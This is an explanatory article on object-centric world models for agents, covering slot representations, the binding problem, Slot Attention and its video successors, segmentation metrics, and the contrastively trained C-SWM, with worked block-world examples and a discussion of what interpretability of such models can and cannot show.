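# Object-centric world models and the interpretability of agents

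## What an object-centric world model is

An object-centric world model is a machine-learning model that represents an environment as a collection of separate objects and predicts how the environment will change. World models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. Researchers build them so that such a system can predict an action's results before taking it. Many world models compress a whole scene into one list of numbers, while an object-centric one keeps a short list for each object. Researchers hope this will improve predictions and make the model easier to interpret. For example, if one list represents only a red block, a person should be able to find the block's position in that list. It is still unclear how far these hopes are justified, and how much being able to read the lists would help people understand why a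 system acts as it does.

### Agents and their world models

An agent is a program or robot that observes an environment and acts on it. At each step, it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and its policy, the part that chooses actions, responds. The environment then changes, partly because of that action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy improves by acting in the real environment and collecting a numerical reward. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that this takes a lot of real interaction, which can be slow or dangerous for a robot or a car, and that the resulting policy fits only one task. A world model separates learning how the environment works from deciding what to do in it, so the same model can serve a new goal.

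The simplest world model has two parts. An encoder E turns the observation *o* into a latent state *z* = E(*o*), which is a vector or set of vectors representing the observation. A transition model T takes that latent state and an action *a* and predicts the next latent state, T(*z*, *a*). Many models have more parts. Oh's generic version adds a recurrent state, which carries information over from earlier steps, and a decoder, which turns latent states back into images. It also predicts probabilities over several outcomes rather than a single outcome.

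A world model produces a rollout, a simulated sequence of events, by using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction. Rollouts make a world model useful for planning because an agent can compare several of them before it acts.

In *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019) tested their model on a 5 by 5 grid with five movable blocks, each with its own shape and colour. Each observation is a 50 by 50 pixel image with three colour values per pixel, or 7,500 numbers. An action selects one block and one of four directions, which makes 20 possible actions. The only rule of motion is that the selected block moves one cell unless the target cell is occupied or outside the grid. Two blocks never share a cell, so there are 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 6,375,600 possible arrangements. The training data held 100,000 steps, enough to cover fewer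 than one arrangement in sixty, so a model that predicts well on new arrangements must have learned something general.

A slot is one of a fixed number of vectors, each meant to describe one object. In this example, the red block is in column 1, row 2 (counting columns from the left and rows from the bottom), and the blue block is immediately to its right. The table shows the state as five slots and as a single vector, before and after the red block moves up one cell.

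| | Before | After red moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Red slot | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Blue slot | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Green slot | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Yellow slot | (5, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Purple slot | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Single vector | (1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 21, 23, 27) | (1, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16, 21, 22, 24, 28) |

The single vector in this example is a running total. Its first entry is red's column, its second adds red's row, its third adds blue's column, and so on through all ten coordinates. Anyone who knows this rule can recover every position by subtracting each entry from the next. Without the rule, the vector is close to useless to a reader, who can't tell what an entry such as 15 means. When one block moved by one cell, nine of the ten numbers changed. A trained network doesn't come with such a rule, and it may mix the coordinates in a much messier way than adding them.

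Learned slots are also less tidy than the ones in the table. Kipf and colleagues found that the two numbers in each slot matched the block's true position only up to a linear transformation, so a plot of the latent states showed the grid rotated or mirrored. A person still needs to know this simple transformation to read a block's position from its slot.

A model that uses the slots is object-centric, while one that uses the single vector is scene-centric, because its latent state describes the whole scene without dividing it by object.

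### The binding problem

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* that binding is hard even for a well-trained network if it represents a whole scene in one vector. Binding means grouping the features that belong to one object and keeping them apart from the features of other objects. If a network has one feature each for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", a red apple switches on two of them. A red apple next to a green pear switches on all four, but so does a green apple next to a red pear. The network then has the same code for two different scenes, a problem known as the "superposition catastrophe".

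The same problem arises with the blocks. Suppose the vector has one entry for each colour, column and row, and an entry is switched on when any block in the image has that property. The vector then records that something is red and that something is in column 5, but whether the block in column 5 is the red one cannot be recovered from it.

A network can preserve these facts by reserving separate entries for each object, such as one for red's column, one for red's row and one for blue's column. Greff and colleagues object that features specific to each object lack a common format, which makes objects hard to compare. What the network learns about pushing the red block also doesn't carry over to the blue one. Slots are meant to provide both separation and a common format. Each object gets its own vector, and the same weights process every vector, so that the second number means the same thing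 in each. Five slots of two numbers each, laid end to end, also form a vector of ten numbers, but slots differ from reserved entries in how the network produces and uses those numbers.

So a single vector can be unreadable for two reasons. The colour-column-row code loses the information about which block is where, while the running total keeps that information but makes each number depend on several blocks at once. A person who cannot find the red block in a latent state cannot tell from that alone which reason applies. Ordinary training does not favour a readable code over the running total, because the prediction error is already low if the transition model can predict well from it.

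If all slots are alike, the model needs a way to assign objects to them, or every slot will end up with the same content. Greff and colleagues describe several approaches, each with a drawback. If each slot is tied to a fixed region of the image, an object that moves may change slots and lose its identity. If each slot is tied to a category of object, two objects of the same category cannot both have one. Slot Attention, a method in which slots compete for parts of the image, keeps the slots interchangeable and assigns objects to them anew for each image.

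The binding argument is about generalisation more than legibility. Greff and colleagues make the large claim that the binding problem explains why neural networks fail to generalise as people do. They mention earlier proposals for getting around the problem in ordinary networks and find none of them convincing. But their argument concerns which formats make objects easy to represent. It does not prove that a network without slots never keeps objects apart, and only experiments on such networks can settle that.

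### What "interpretable" can mean

Kipf and colleagues call their model's representations interpretable, as do many people who work on slots. The word can mean at least three things: that a person can read the state, that a person can follow the predicted dynamics, or that the agent's decisions depend on what the person read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the first two, treating the state space and the transition function as components that researchers can make understandable independently. The blocks example shows why all three need to be checked separately.

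Suppose the slots are perfectly readable, so the red slot gives red's position in every arrangement. A person runs the model to predict what happens if red moves right. It predicts that red stays at (1, 2), which is correct because blue is in the way. But the transition model is a neural network, and correct input and output positions do not reveal the rule it uses. The prediction may depend on blue's position, as it should. Or red's attempts to move right from that cell may have mostly failed in the training data, so the network learned that red stays there wherever blue is. Both rules give the same answer in this arrangement. To tell them apart, the person can change the blue slot to (4, 4) and run the prediction again. If the model still predicts that red stays at (1, 2), it has the wrong rule. This kind of deliberate change is called an intervention. Readable slots make interventions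 much easier because the person knows which numbers to change, but interventions are still needed to test which rule the model uses.

Kipf and colleagues held four blocks fixed and plotted every predicted move of the remaining one. The plot showed the grid and the fact that moves into occupied cells had no effect. So for the blocks, a person can read the state and follow much of the dynamics. The same model was less readable on two Atari video games. Kipf and colleagues attribute this partly to objects that look alike and objects that play different roles.

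Even if a person can read the slots and follow the predictions, the agent's decisions may not depend on either. For example, an agent that has to bring the red block to the top right corner might start by moving it up. The person checks the world model, sees that it correctly predicts the blue block would stop the red one from moving right, and concludes that the agent went up to get around the blue block. This explanation is plausible but could be false. The policy might have learned to go up first in every arrangement, or it might take the raw image as input and never use the slots. The test is again to move the blue block away, but this time to see whether the agent's choice changes, not just the prediction.

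The original block experiments are an extreme case because the actions were random and didn't depend on the model at all. Kipf and colleagues were studying how to learn a model, and they left planning to future work. The positions were readable and the model predicted blocked moves correctly, but we can't learn anything about an agent's reasons from the readable plots.

A less artificial case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*. They trained a policy to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, and they trained it entirely inside the world model's predictions. The model could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. The policy nevertheless survived for about 1,100 time steps on average in the real game, where 750 counts as success. Someone who inspected the world model would have found a real error about the monsters, and would have learned little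 from it about why the agent did well. (Nobody tested which parts of the latent state the policy relied on, so it is possible that the count mattered a bit.)

Decisions can also depend on information that nobody can interpret. In a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber first gave the policy only the encoder's description of the current frame, and it scored 632 on average. When they added the internal state of the network that predicts future frames, the average rose to 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the task. That internal state was a plain vector with no labels, which makes the agent hard to check because its decisions depend on numbers with no known meaning.

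### From 1990 to 2026

The basic idea of a world model predates the deep learning boom. Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, described a model network that learns to predict the future inputs of a control network, including inputs that signal "pain". The model network then stands in for the environment, and the control network's weights change to reduce the predicted pain. He presented this as extending earlier work by Werbos, Jordan, Munro and others. In the same year, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, used a chain of learned world models to improve a plan before carrying it out. Ha and Schmidhuber applied the idea to raw video in 2018, with an encoder that compressed each frame of a racing game into 32 numbers and a policy of only 867 parameters. Their model was scene-centric, with one vector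 per frame. From about 2016, other researchers built networks that predict how several objects interact, and soon afterwards some of these networks learned from pixels. Kipf and colleagues combined world models with this object-based prediction in a model that learns its slots and its transitions together, by contrasting real transitions with false ones.

By 2026 object-centric models are one branch of a large field. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of representation: pixels, continuous latent vectors, discrete tokens, joint embeddings (where the model predicts a representation of the missing or future input instead of the input itself), structured and object-centric states, and three-dimensional maps of occupied space. Most of the systems it picks out as milestones, including all those described here, come from other branches and are not built around one vector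 per object. The Dreamer agents learn behaviour from rollouts in latent space. DeepMind's MuZero predicts only the quantities it needs for planning. OpenAI's Sora generates video, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it a world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2, DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos rely on large-scale pretraining and are used for robot planning, interactive environments and physical AI respectively.

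Part of the disagreement about Sora is over what "world model" means. Oh distinguishes explicit world models, which have a transition model that can run on its own, from implicit ones, in which a network's internal representations capture regularities of the world without a separate transition model. With an explicit model, a person can at least ask the question about red and blue directly, by setting the state, choosing the action and looking at the prediction. An implicit model has no such component to query, so the person has to find both the objects and the dynamics inside a network that nobody divided up in advance.

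## How an image is divided into object slots

An object-centric model has to find the objects in an image before it can predict what they will do. In most work on slots, the model has to learn which pixels belong together without being given the objects' locations. The usual method is Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020), though the block-moving model described above uses a simpler extractor. Many later methods keep Slot Attention almost unchanged and change other parts of the system, especially what the model has to reconstruct during training.

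### Slot Attention step by step

The encoder first turns the image into a set of features. Each feature is a vector that describes one small region of the image and its position. A real image gives hundreds of features, but this example uses three, two on the red block and one on the blue block.

The model then draws its starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training. Without the randomness, all slots would end up with the same content. Drawing them from one distribution also lets a user run the model with more slots at test time than in training.

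Next the model repeats four steps, three times over in the original experiments. Features have the index *i* and slots the index *j*.

1. Scores. Learned linear maps turn each feature into a key *k*(i) and a value *v*(i), and each slot into a query *q*(j). The score is *M*(i, j) = *k*(i) · *q*(j) / √D, where D is the length of these vectors. A high score means that the slot matches the feature.
2. Competition. A softmax over the slots turns scores into shares: *a*(i, j) = exp *M*(i, j) / Σₗ exp *M*(i, l). The shares of any one feature add up to 1, so one slot can gain a larger share only if other slots lose some of theirs.
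3. Averaging. Each slot's shares are rescaled to add up to 1 over the features, *w*(i, j) = *a*(i, j) / Σₗ *a*(l, j), and the update for slot *j* is the weighted mean Σᵢ *w*(i, j) *v*(i).
4. Update. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that blends an old state with new input in learned proportions, combines the slot with its update. Another small network then adds a correction.

Suppose slot 1 happens to match the two red features and slot 2 the blue one.

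| | Red feature A | Red feature B | Blue feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for slots 1 and 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Slot 1's share | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Slot 2's share | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Slot 1's weight | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Slot 2's weight | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

If a red feature has the value (1, 0) and a blue feature has the value (0, 1), slot 1's update is (0.94, 0.06) and slot 2's is (0.21, 0.79). Slot 1 now holds mostly red and slot 2 mostly blue, so their queries will probably match those features better in the next round.

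The competition between slots doesn't affect the weights in this example, because the two slots match different features. Ordinary attention, which takes the softmax over the features instead of the slots, would produce exactly the same weights. If red feature A had scores of (2, 2) instead, both slots would match it equally well. Ordinary attention would still give it a weight of 0.47 in slot 1. Slot Attention would give slot 1 only half of that feature, so its weight would drop to 0.33, while the weight of red feature B would rise to 0.59. Slot 1 would then move towards the region that slot 2 doesn't match. Locatello and colleagues plotted the shares for each round and found that a slot still covered parts of several objects after the first round, but had begun to settle on one by the second.

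To train the model, a decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size picture and a mask with one number per pixel. Another softmax over the slots makes the mask values at each pixel add up to 1, and the reconstructed image is the sum of the slots' pictures weighted by their masks. Training reduces the squared difference between this reconstruction and the original image. Although this objective has no explicit term for objects, slots can come to match them because each slot is a small vector that has to describe its part of the image on its own, and pixels from one object are easier to describe together than pixels from two.

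The masks are also useful to a person, since they show which pixels each slot accounts for.

### Scoring the masks

Researchers compare these masks with the true outlines of the objects using two scores.

The foreground adjusted Rand index (FG-ARI) measures how well the predicted masks group foreground pixels into objects, ignoring the background. Of the P pairs of foreground pixels, A pairs lie within one true object, B pairs lie within one predicted mask, and S pairs do both. Random grouping would give about E = AB / P pairs that do both, and the score is (S − E) / (½(A + B) − E). A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

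The other score, mean best overlap (mBO), is simpler. For each true object, it takes the predicted mask that overlaps it best and divides the number of pixels they share by the number that either covers. It then averages these ratios over the objects.

Take an image in which the red block and the blue block each cover four pixels.

| Predicted masks | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| One exact mask per block | 1.00 | 1.00 |
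| One mask per block, each with four background pixels added | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Red exact, blue split into two halves | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Both blocks in one mask | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Exact masks in two frames, but the slots swap blocks in between | −0.07 | 0.33 |

In the third row, A is 12, B and S are both 8, and P is 28. Loose edges don't affect FG-ARI, because they lie in the background. Sloppy masks and merged blocks get the same mBO score. *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2023) describes FG-ARI as mainly measuring how well objects are split and mBO as measuring how closely the masks fit.

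The last row uses the video versions, which treat an object's pixels in all frames as one group. The same masks would get 1.00 on both scores if each frame were scored separately. The video versions are the relevant ones for following an object through a slot. Neither score measures whether the slot's vector contains anything useful, and both require true outlines for comparison. Papers usually multiply the scores by 100, as the rest of this section does.

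### The results of 2020

Locatello and colleagues tested Slot Attention on three sets of simple computer-generated images. It scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, which shows up to six plain three-dimensional shapes, 91.3 on Multi-dSprites, with up to five flat shapes, and 99.5 on Tetrominoes, with three Tetris-like pieces. These are adjusted Rand scores that exclude the background, so they correspond to FG-ARI. An earlier method, IODINE, scored 98.8, 76.7 and 99.2, but took about seven days to train on CLEVR6, compared with one for Slot Attention. A version that replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network, which filled the slots in a fixed order, scored only 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1. Both versions had separate vectors, so the large difference came from how the model filled them.

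After training with seven slots on CLEVR6, whose scenes contain at most six objects, the model also segmented scenes with up to ten objects well when the researchers gave it eleven slots.

Colour might have made these tests too easy. The score barely changed on a greyscale version of CLEVR6, at 98.5, but it was only 69.4 on white shapes against a black background, where shape was the only cue. As Locatello and colleagues expected, complicated backgrounds and textures also caused trouble.

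### From single images to video

Slot Attention assigns objects to slots anew for each image, so the red block may be in slot 1 in one frame and slot 4 in the next. A transition model that predicts slot 1 would then learn about a different object each time.

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAVi, short for Slot Attention for Video, which carries slots over from one frame to the next. For each frame, a correction step runs Slot Attention, starting from the slots the model already has. A prediction step then lets the slots exchange information and produces the starting slots for the next frame. The prediction step is a transition model without actions. On CATER, a set of videos of simple shapes, SAVi scored 92.8 on video FG-ARI, compared with 7.3 for Slot Attention applied to each frame separately.

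That test still used plain shapes. For more realistic videos, the researchers trained SAVi to predict each frame's optical flow instead of reconstructing the frame. Optical flow is how far and in which direction each part of the image is moving. They also gave the model a hint in the first frame, such as the centre of each object. Given those centres, it scored 78.3 on videos of scanned household objects against photographic backgrounds. *SAVi++*, a 2022 follow-up, extended the approach to real video by using depth measurements as targets. Both methods depend on information that most videos don't include.

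Without hints or motion data, SAVi did badly on realistic scenes. Zadaianchuk and colleagues compared it with a baseline that cuts every frame into the same rectangular blocks regardless of content. On MOVi-C, a set of computer-generated videos of realistic objects, the blocks scored 24.2 and SAVi 22.2. On six-frame clips from YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos, the blocks scored 24 and SAVi 11.1.

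### Pretrained features as the target

Reconstruction works for plain shapes but fails for realistic ones. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) proposes that this happens because pixels are too easy a target. A model can reduce most of its error by getting the colours roughly right, but colours identify objects only when each object has its own. A patterned shirt contains many colours, and a grey cat on a grey sofa is the same colour as its surroundings. Making the model larger didn't solve the problem in the paper's experiments.

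The paper's method, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention but trains the slots to reconstruct the image's DINO features instead of its pixels. DINO is a vision network already trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs. The loss is ‖*y* − *h*‖², where *h* is the DINO features and *y* is the decoder's output from the slots. DINO's features tend to be alike within an object even where the colours differ, so grouping by object makes them easier to reconstruct. According to the paper, DINOSAUR was the first unsupervised object-centric model to work on varied real photographs.

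DINO features also have a weakness as a target, because they mostly describe what kind of thing a region shows. Two dogs therefore have similar features, and so do their heads. In *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024) found that training a small extra network to adjust the features made individuals easier to tell apart. Video FG-ARI rose from 33.7 to 38.0 on YouTube-VIS, but by less than one point on MOVi-C, where the objects in a scene usually belong to different categories.

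DINOSAUR works on still images, and reconstructing a frame's features gives a model no reason to use motion. VideoSAUR, by Zadaianchuk and colleagues, adds a prediction target that depends on motion. For every patch of the current frame, it computes how similar the patch's features are to those of every patch in a later frame, usually the next one. A softmax turns these similarities into probabilities of where the patch's content has moved, and the model has to predict those probabilities from its slots. The probabilities for patches that move together are related, so storing those patches in the same slot is efficient.

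On MOVi-C, training on this target alone gave an FG-ARI of 60.8, compared with 40.2 for reconstructing features. On YouTube-VIS, it gave only 26.2, compared with 35.4 for reconstruction, and training on both targets together gave 39.5. Motion seems to help most on real video when something else already indicates what the objects are.

### Keeping a slot on the same object

Starting each frame from the previous frame's slots encourages a slot to stay with its object, but the training of DINOSAUR and VideoSAUR doesn't directly penalise a slot for switching objects. If a red block passes behind a blue one, the red block's slot may end up representing something else.

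SlotContrast, which Manasyan and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, adds such a penalty. It uses a contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The matching pair is the same slot in two consecutive frames. The negative samples, or mismatched examples, are all other slots, including those from other videos in the same training batch. For slot *i*, the loss as they implement it is

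−log [ exp(sim(*i*, *i*) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(*i*, *k*) / τ) ],

where sim(*i*, *k*) is the cosine similarity between slot *i* in one frame and slot *k* in the next, and τ is a constant that they set to 0.1. Say there are only two slots, and a slot has a similarity of 0.9 with the next frame's vector for the same object and 0.5 with the vector for the other object. If each slot stays on its object, the loss is about 0.02. If they swap, it is about 4.0.

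The contrastive loss works better when its negative samples include slots from other videos. If they came only from the same video, a model could satisfy the loss by starting with very different slots and keeping them different, regardless of what the video shows. Every video starts from the same initial slots, so when slot 1 of one video also has to differ from slot 1 of another, the difference has to come from the videos' content. On MOVi-C, video FG-ARI was 49.7 without the contrastive loss, 54.8 with negative samples from the same video, and 69.3 with negative samples from the whole batch. The model also has to reconstruct DINO-style features, which keeps each slot tied to what is in its part of the image.

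The table lists video FG-ARI first and mBO second. Manasyan and colleagues report both scores for whole videos. MOVi-E is like MOVi-C with more objects and a moving camera.

| | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVi, no hints | 22.2 / 13.6 | 42.8 / 16.0 | not given |
| VideoSAUR | 64.8 / 38.9 | 73.9 / 35.6 | 28.9 / 26.3 |
| VideoSAUR with newer DINOv2 features | 62.1 / 25.5 | 77.1 / 34.4 | 31.2 / 29.7 |
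| SlotContrast | 69.3 / 32.7 | 82.9 / 29.2 | 38.0 / 33.7 |

SlotContrast separates and tracks objects best on all three datasets, but on the computer-generated ones its masks fit the objects less closely than those of the original VideoSAUR. For interpreting a world model, good separation and tracking probably matter more than closely fitting masks. Someone who wants to know where the red block is can still use a mask that spills over its edge, but a slot that moves to another block is much less useful.

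Scores on real video are still low, even within single frames. SlotContrast's single-frame FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS is 45.1, only about seven points above its score for whole videos. So the model often fails to separate objects in the first place, and losing track of them over time is not the main problem there.

Some world models already use SlotContrast. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared it with VideoSAUR on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. SlotContrast gave the agent, the block and the target a slot each, while VideoSAUR split them across several slots and mixed them with the background. Better mask scores also correlated with more successful planning on this task, up to a point.

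### Particles with a stated position

Even a slot that follows the red block perfectly is a list of unlabelled numbers, and a person has to find which of them, if any, encode the block's position. Deep Latent Particles, a method from Daniel and Tamar (2022), avoids part of this problem by fixing what some of the numbers mean. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano et al., 2025) builds on a video version of the method, which represents a scene as a set of particles, each with a position in the image, a depth, a scale, a transparency and a vector for its appearance. The decoder uses these fields to redraw the image, and the model learns them without labels.

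A person could read the red block's position field directly, without the rotation or mirroring that the learned slots of the block-moving model needed. They could also change the position without changing the appearance. But the appearance vector is as unlabelled as any slot, and the position is the particle's location in the picture, not the block's location in the room.

A labelled field can also hold a wrong value. Ferraro and colleagues trained a model of this kind on a simulated robot arm that lifts a block, and looked at 39 moments of contact. The particle's position, scale and appearance began to change up to ten frames before the arm touched the block, when the arm was only close to it in the image. A person reading the position field would have thought the block moved before anything pushed it. The researchers suspect that this disturbance made it harder for an agent to learn from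 the particles.

### How slots fail

A model has to learn slots that match objects, and training often fails to produce them. The failures below matter for interpretability because a person who reads or edits a slot assumes it stands for one whole object.

An object may be split over several slots. Manasyan and colleagues explain that models based on Slot Attention typically use every slot they have, so objects tend to be split when an image has few objects and the model has many slots. In the earlier example, a person moved the blue block's slot to test whether the model's prediction for the red block depended on it. If the blue block occupies two slots, moving one of them moves only part of the block and leaves the rest in the way. The prediction may not change, and the person would wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on the blue block.

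In the opposite failure, one slot represents two objects. Then no set of numbers belongs to the blue block alone, and moving it risks changing the red one. This is more likely when objects look alike, and it can also happen when a model has too few slots. Manasyan and colleagues ran SlotContrast with 15 slots on MOVi-E, where scenes contain up to 23 objects. In the fullest scenes, some objects must share a slot or go without one, and the average FG-ARI of 82.9 doesn't show which ones.

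Slots can also exchange objects between frames, and they normally do in a model trained on still images. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) address this as SAVi does, by starting each frame from the last frame's slots. Slots can still exchange objects when one object hides another. To measure this, Manasyan and colleagues used 60 MOVi-C videos in which an object disappears completely and comes back. On the hidden objects, SlotContrast reached an mBO of 21, a small improvement on the low score of 16 for a model that only reconstructs features. If an exchange goes unnoticed, a person may read accurate information from the slots but attribute it to the wrong object.

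Much of this depends on the number of slots, which usually has to be chosen in advance. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov et al., 2026) sets it to the largest number of objects that can appear, plus one for the background. That works in a simulator, where the maximum is known, but is harder to apply to a street or a kitchen. Even one slot for the background may be too few. SlotContrast uses two or three for it in MOVi-C, and in the original Slot Attention experiments a uniform background was spread over all slots. Some methods, including *QASA* (2026), adjust the number of slots. SlotContrast leaves some slots inactive without being given the number of objects, which brings its counts closer to the true ones. But it also starts from a fixed set of learned slots instead of random draws, which raised its MOVi-C score from 62.9 to 69.3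 but prevents slots from being added at test time.

Sometimes the slots don't follow objects. In one of five training runs on Tetrominoes, Slot Attention cut the image into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues excluded that run from their reported score of 99.5. It was easy to spot because its reconstruction error was much higher. This kind of failure is common on realistic images, where the slots divide the picture into regular blocks. In *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) trace some of the inconsistency on single images to background noise that draws slots away from objects. They add one module that cleans up the attention and another that gives each slot a cue about where to attend.

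The right division isn't always clear. A robot's gripper is part of its arm when the arm swings, but a separate object when it closes on a block. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues gave SAVi hints partly so that a person could choose the division by pointing at either the whole object or a part. SlotContrast has no such control, so it may produce a division that scores poorly but suits the task, or one that scores well but doesn't suit it.

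## Learning slots and dynamics by contrasting real with false transitions

Slot Attention and the methods built on it learn slots by reconstructing an image or its features. But an agent needs slots mainly to predict what its actions will do, and a model can learn them directly from that task. The block-moving model by Kipf and colleagues, C-SWM (contrastively trained structured world model), does this and never reconstructs an image during training. It learns to predict its next latent state while keeping the latent states of different scenes apart.

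### What pixel errors can miss

A reconstruction loss normally gives every pixel the same weight, so small objects hardly affect it. Kipf and colleagues give a bullet in an Atari game as a typical case. In the 50 by 50 pixel images of the block world, a block covers 10 by 10 pixels, or 4% of the image, while a bullet of 2 by 2 pixels would cover 0.16%. A model that leaves out the bullet can still get more than 99.8% of the image right, but it can't predict that the bullet is about to hit the spaceship below. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) criticizes Slot Attention for the same reason, because models trained on pixels tend to reproduce large, static regions and lose small details that matter.

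The same loss also rewards a model for reproducing a detailed background that has no effect on anything. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) tested how much this matters by replacing pixel reconstruction with a contrastive loss on a standard set of simulated control tasks. The two kinds of training did equally well in plain scenes, but the contrastive model did significantly better when the scenes contained simple distractors or natural video in the background. The harm from pixel reconstruction therefore seems to depend on how much of the image is irrelevant. The experiments were small and used an older architecture.

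### Why predicting latent states invites collapse

Dropping the decoder avoids the need to reconstruct pixels, but training the encoder and transition model together with the error in the predicted latent state as the only loss allows a useless solution. The encoder can give every image the same latent state, and the transition model can always predict that state. The prediction error is then zero for all 6.4 million arrangements of the blocks, although the latent state contains no information about any of them.

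This failure is called collapse. Reconstruction normally prevents it, because a decoder can't draw different images from the same latent state. But when Kipf and colleagues trained PAIG, a competing model with a built-in physics engine and a pixel loss, all its latent states ended up at a single point in one of four runs.

A model without a decoder therefore needs another training signal to make it assign different latent states to different scenes. C-SWM uses a penalty on latent states that are too close together.

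### From the image to the slots

C-SWM's encoder has two parts. The first, the object extractor, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. It outputs one mask per slot, with values between 0 and 1 that show where that slot's object is in the image. The second, the object encoder, turns each mask into a short vector. This vector is the slot, with two numbers in the block worlds and four in the other tests. The same object encoder processes every mask, so all slots have a common format.

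Because the extractor's filters are fixed after training, the filter that responds to the red block in one image also responds to it in the next. The block therefore stays in the same slot without the tracking that Slot Attention needs for video. This works only if the objects look different from one another.

The blocks are an easy case in two other ways. First, in the flat version of the block world, called 2D shapes, the extractor's filters are exactly the size of one grid cell. This match isn't essential, since a more general extractor did just as well on 3D blocks, a version drawn in perspective in which blocks can partly hide one another. Second, and probably more important, C-SWM receives the action separately for each slot, so its actions are already sorted by object even though its images have no labels. The selected block's slot gets four numbers that give the direction, and every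 other slot gets zeros. Whenever slot 3 receives a direction, the action is an attempt to move the same block, which is a strong hint about what slot 3 should represent.

### The graph network

The transition model predicts how each slot will change, which can depend on the other slots. C-SWM uses a graph network, a neural network that treats the slots as nodes of a graph and passes information along the edges between them.

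The calculation has two steps. First, an edge network takes each ordered pair of slots and produces a vector that describes how slot *i* bears on slot *j*:

*e*(i, j) = f_edge(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ).

Then a node network takes slot *j*, the action on it and the sum of the edge vectors from all other slots, and predicts the change in slot *j*:

Δ*z*ⱼ = f_node(*z*ⱼ, *a*ⱼ, Σᵢ *e*(i, j)), with *i* ≠ *j*.

The predicted next slot is *z*ⱼ + Δ*z*ⱼ. With five blocks, there are 20 edge vectors and five predicted changes. The network uses the same weights for every pair and every slot, so anything it learns about blue blocking red also applies to green blocking yellow. The order of the slots doesn't matter because the network adds the edge vectors together.

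Suppose red is at (1, 2), blue is at (2, 2) and the action is to move red right. The edge vector from blue to red can encode that blue is immediately to the right of red. The node network can combine this with the action and predict no change. If blue were at (4, 4), the edge vector would differ and the node network could predict that red moves one cell. Without edge vectors, the node network would receive only red's position and the action, and would have to make the same prediction in both cases.

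The graph connects every pair of blocks at every step, so a person can learn little from it about which blocks interact. That information is somewhere in the edge vectors, which have no labels. *Contextual Graph Representations* lists this as a drawback of C-SWM, along with its fixed limit on the number of objects. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, from 20 for five objects to 2,450 for fifty.

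### The contrastive loss

The training data consists of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. For every transition, C-SWM also draws a negative sample, which is a state taken at random from the data. The loss uses two distances, both averaged over the K slots. The first is the prediction error,

H = (1/K) Σₖ ‖*z*ₖ + Δ*z*ₖ − *z*′ₖ‖²,

where *z*′ is the latent state of the true next image. The second is the distance between the negative sample *z̃* and the true next state,

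H̃ = (1/K) Σₖ ‖*z̃*ₖ − *z*′ₖ‖².

Kipf and colleagues call these quantities energies, so a low energy means that two states fit together. The loss is

L = H + max(0, γ − H̃).

The constant γ is a margin, set to 1. The first term pulls the prediction towards the true next state. The second pushes the negative sample away from that true state, but only until the distance between them reaches the margin.

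Take a scene with two slots.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted next state | (0.7, 0) | (1, 1) |
| True next state | (0.8, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Negative sample | (0.8, 0.5) | (1, 0.4) |

The prediction is off by 0.1 in slot 1 and exact in slot 2, so H = (0.01 + 0) / 2 = 0.005. The negative sample is 0.5 away in slot 1 and 0.6 away in slot 2, so H̃ = (0.25 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.305. The loss is 0.005 + (1 − 0.305) = 0.700. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so training will mostly move these two scenes apart. (In the actual experiments, all squared distances were also doubled, which would make the loss 0.40.)

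If the model collapsed, both H and H̃ would be 0, and the loss would be 1. Collapse is therefore worse than the imperfect model in the example, and much worse than a good model, whose loss is close to 0.

The idea comes from TransE, a method for storing facts as vectors. It learns vectors so that "Paris" plus "is the capital of" lands near "France". A transition has the same three-part form, with states in place of the entities and an action in place of the relation. The main difference is that C-SWM computes the effect of an action with the transition model, because that effect depends on the state, whereas TransE uses one fixed vector for each relation.

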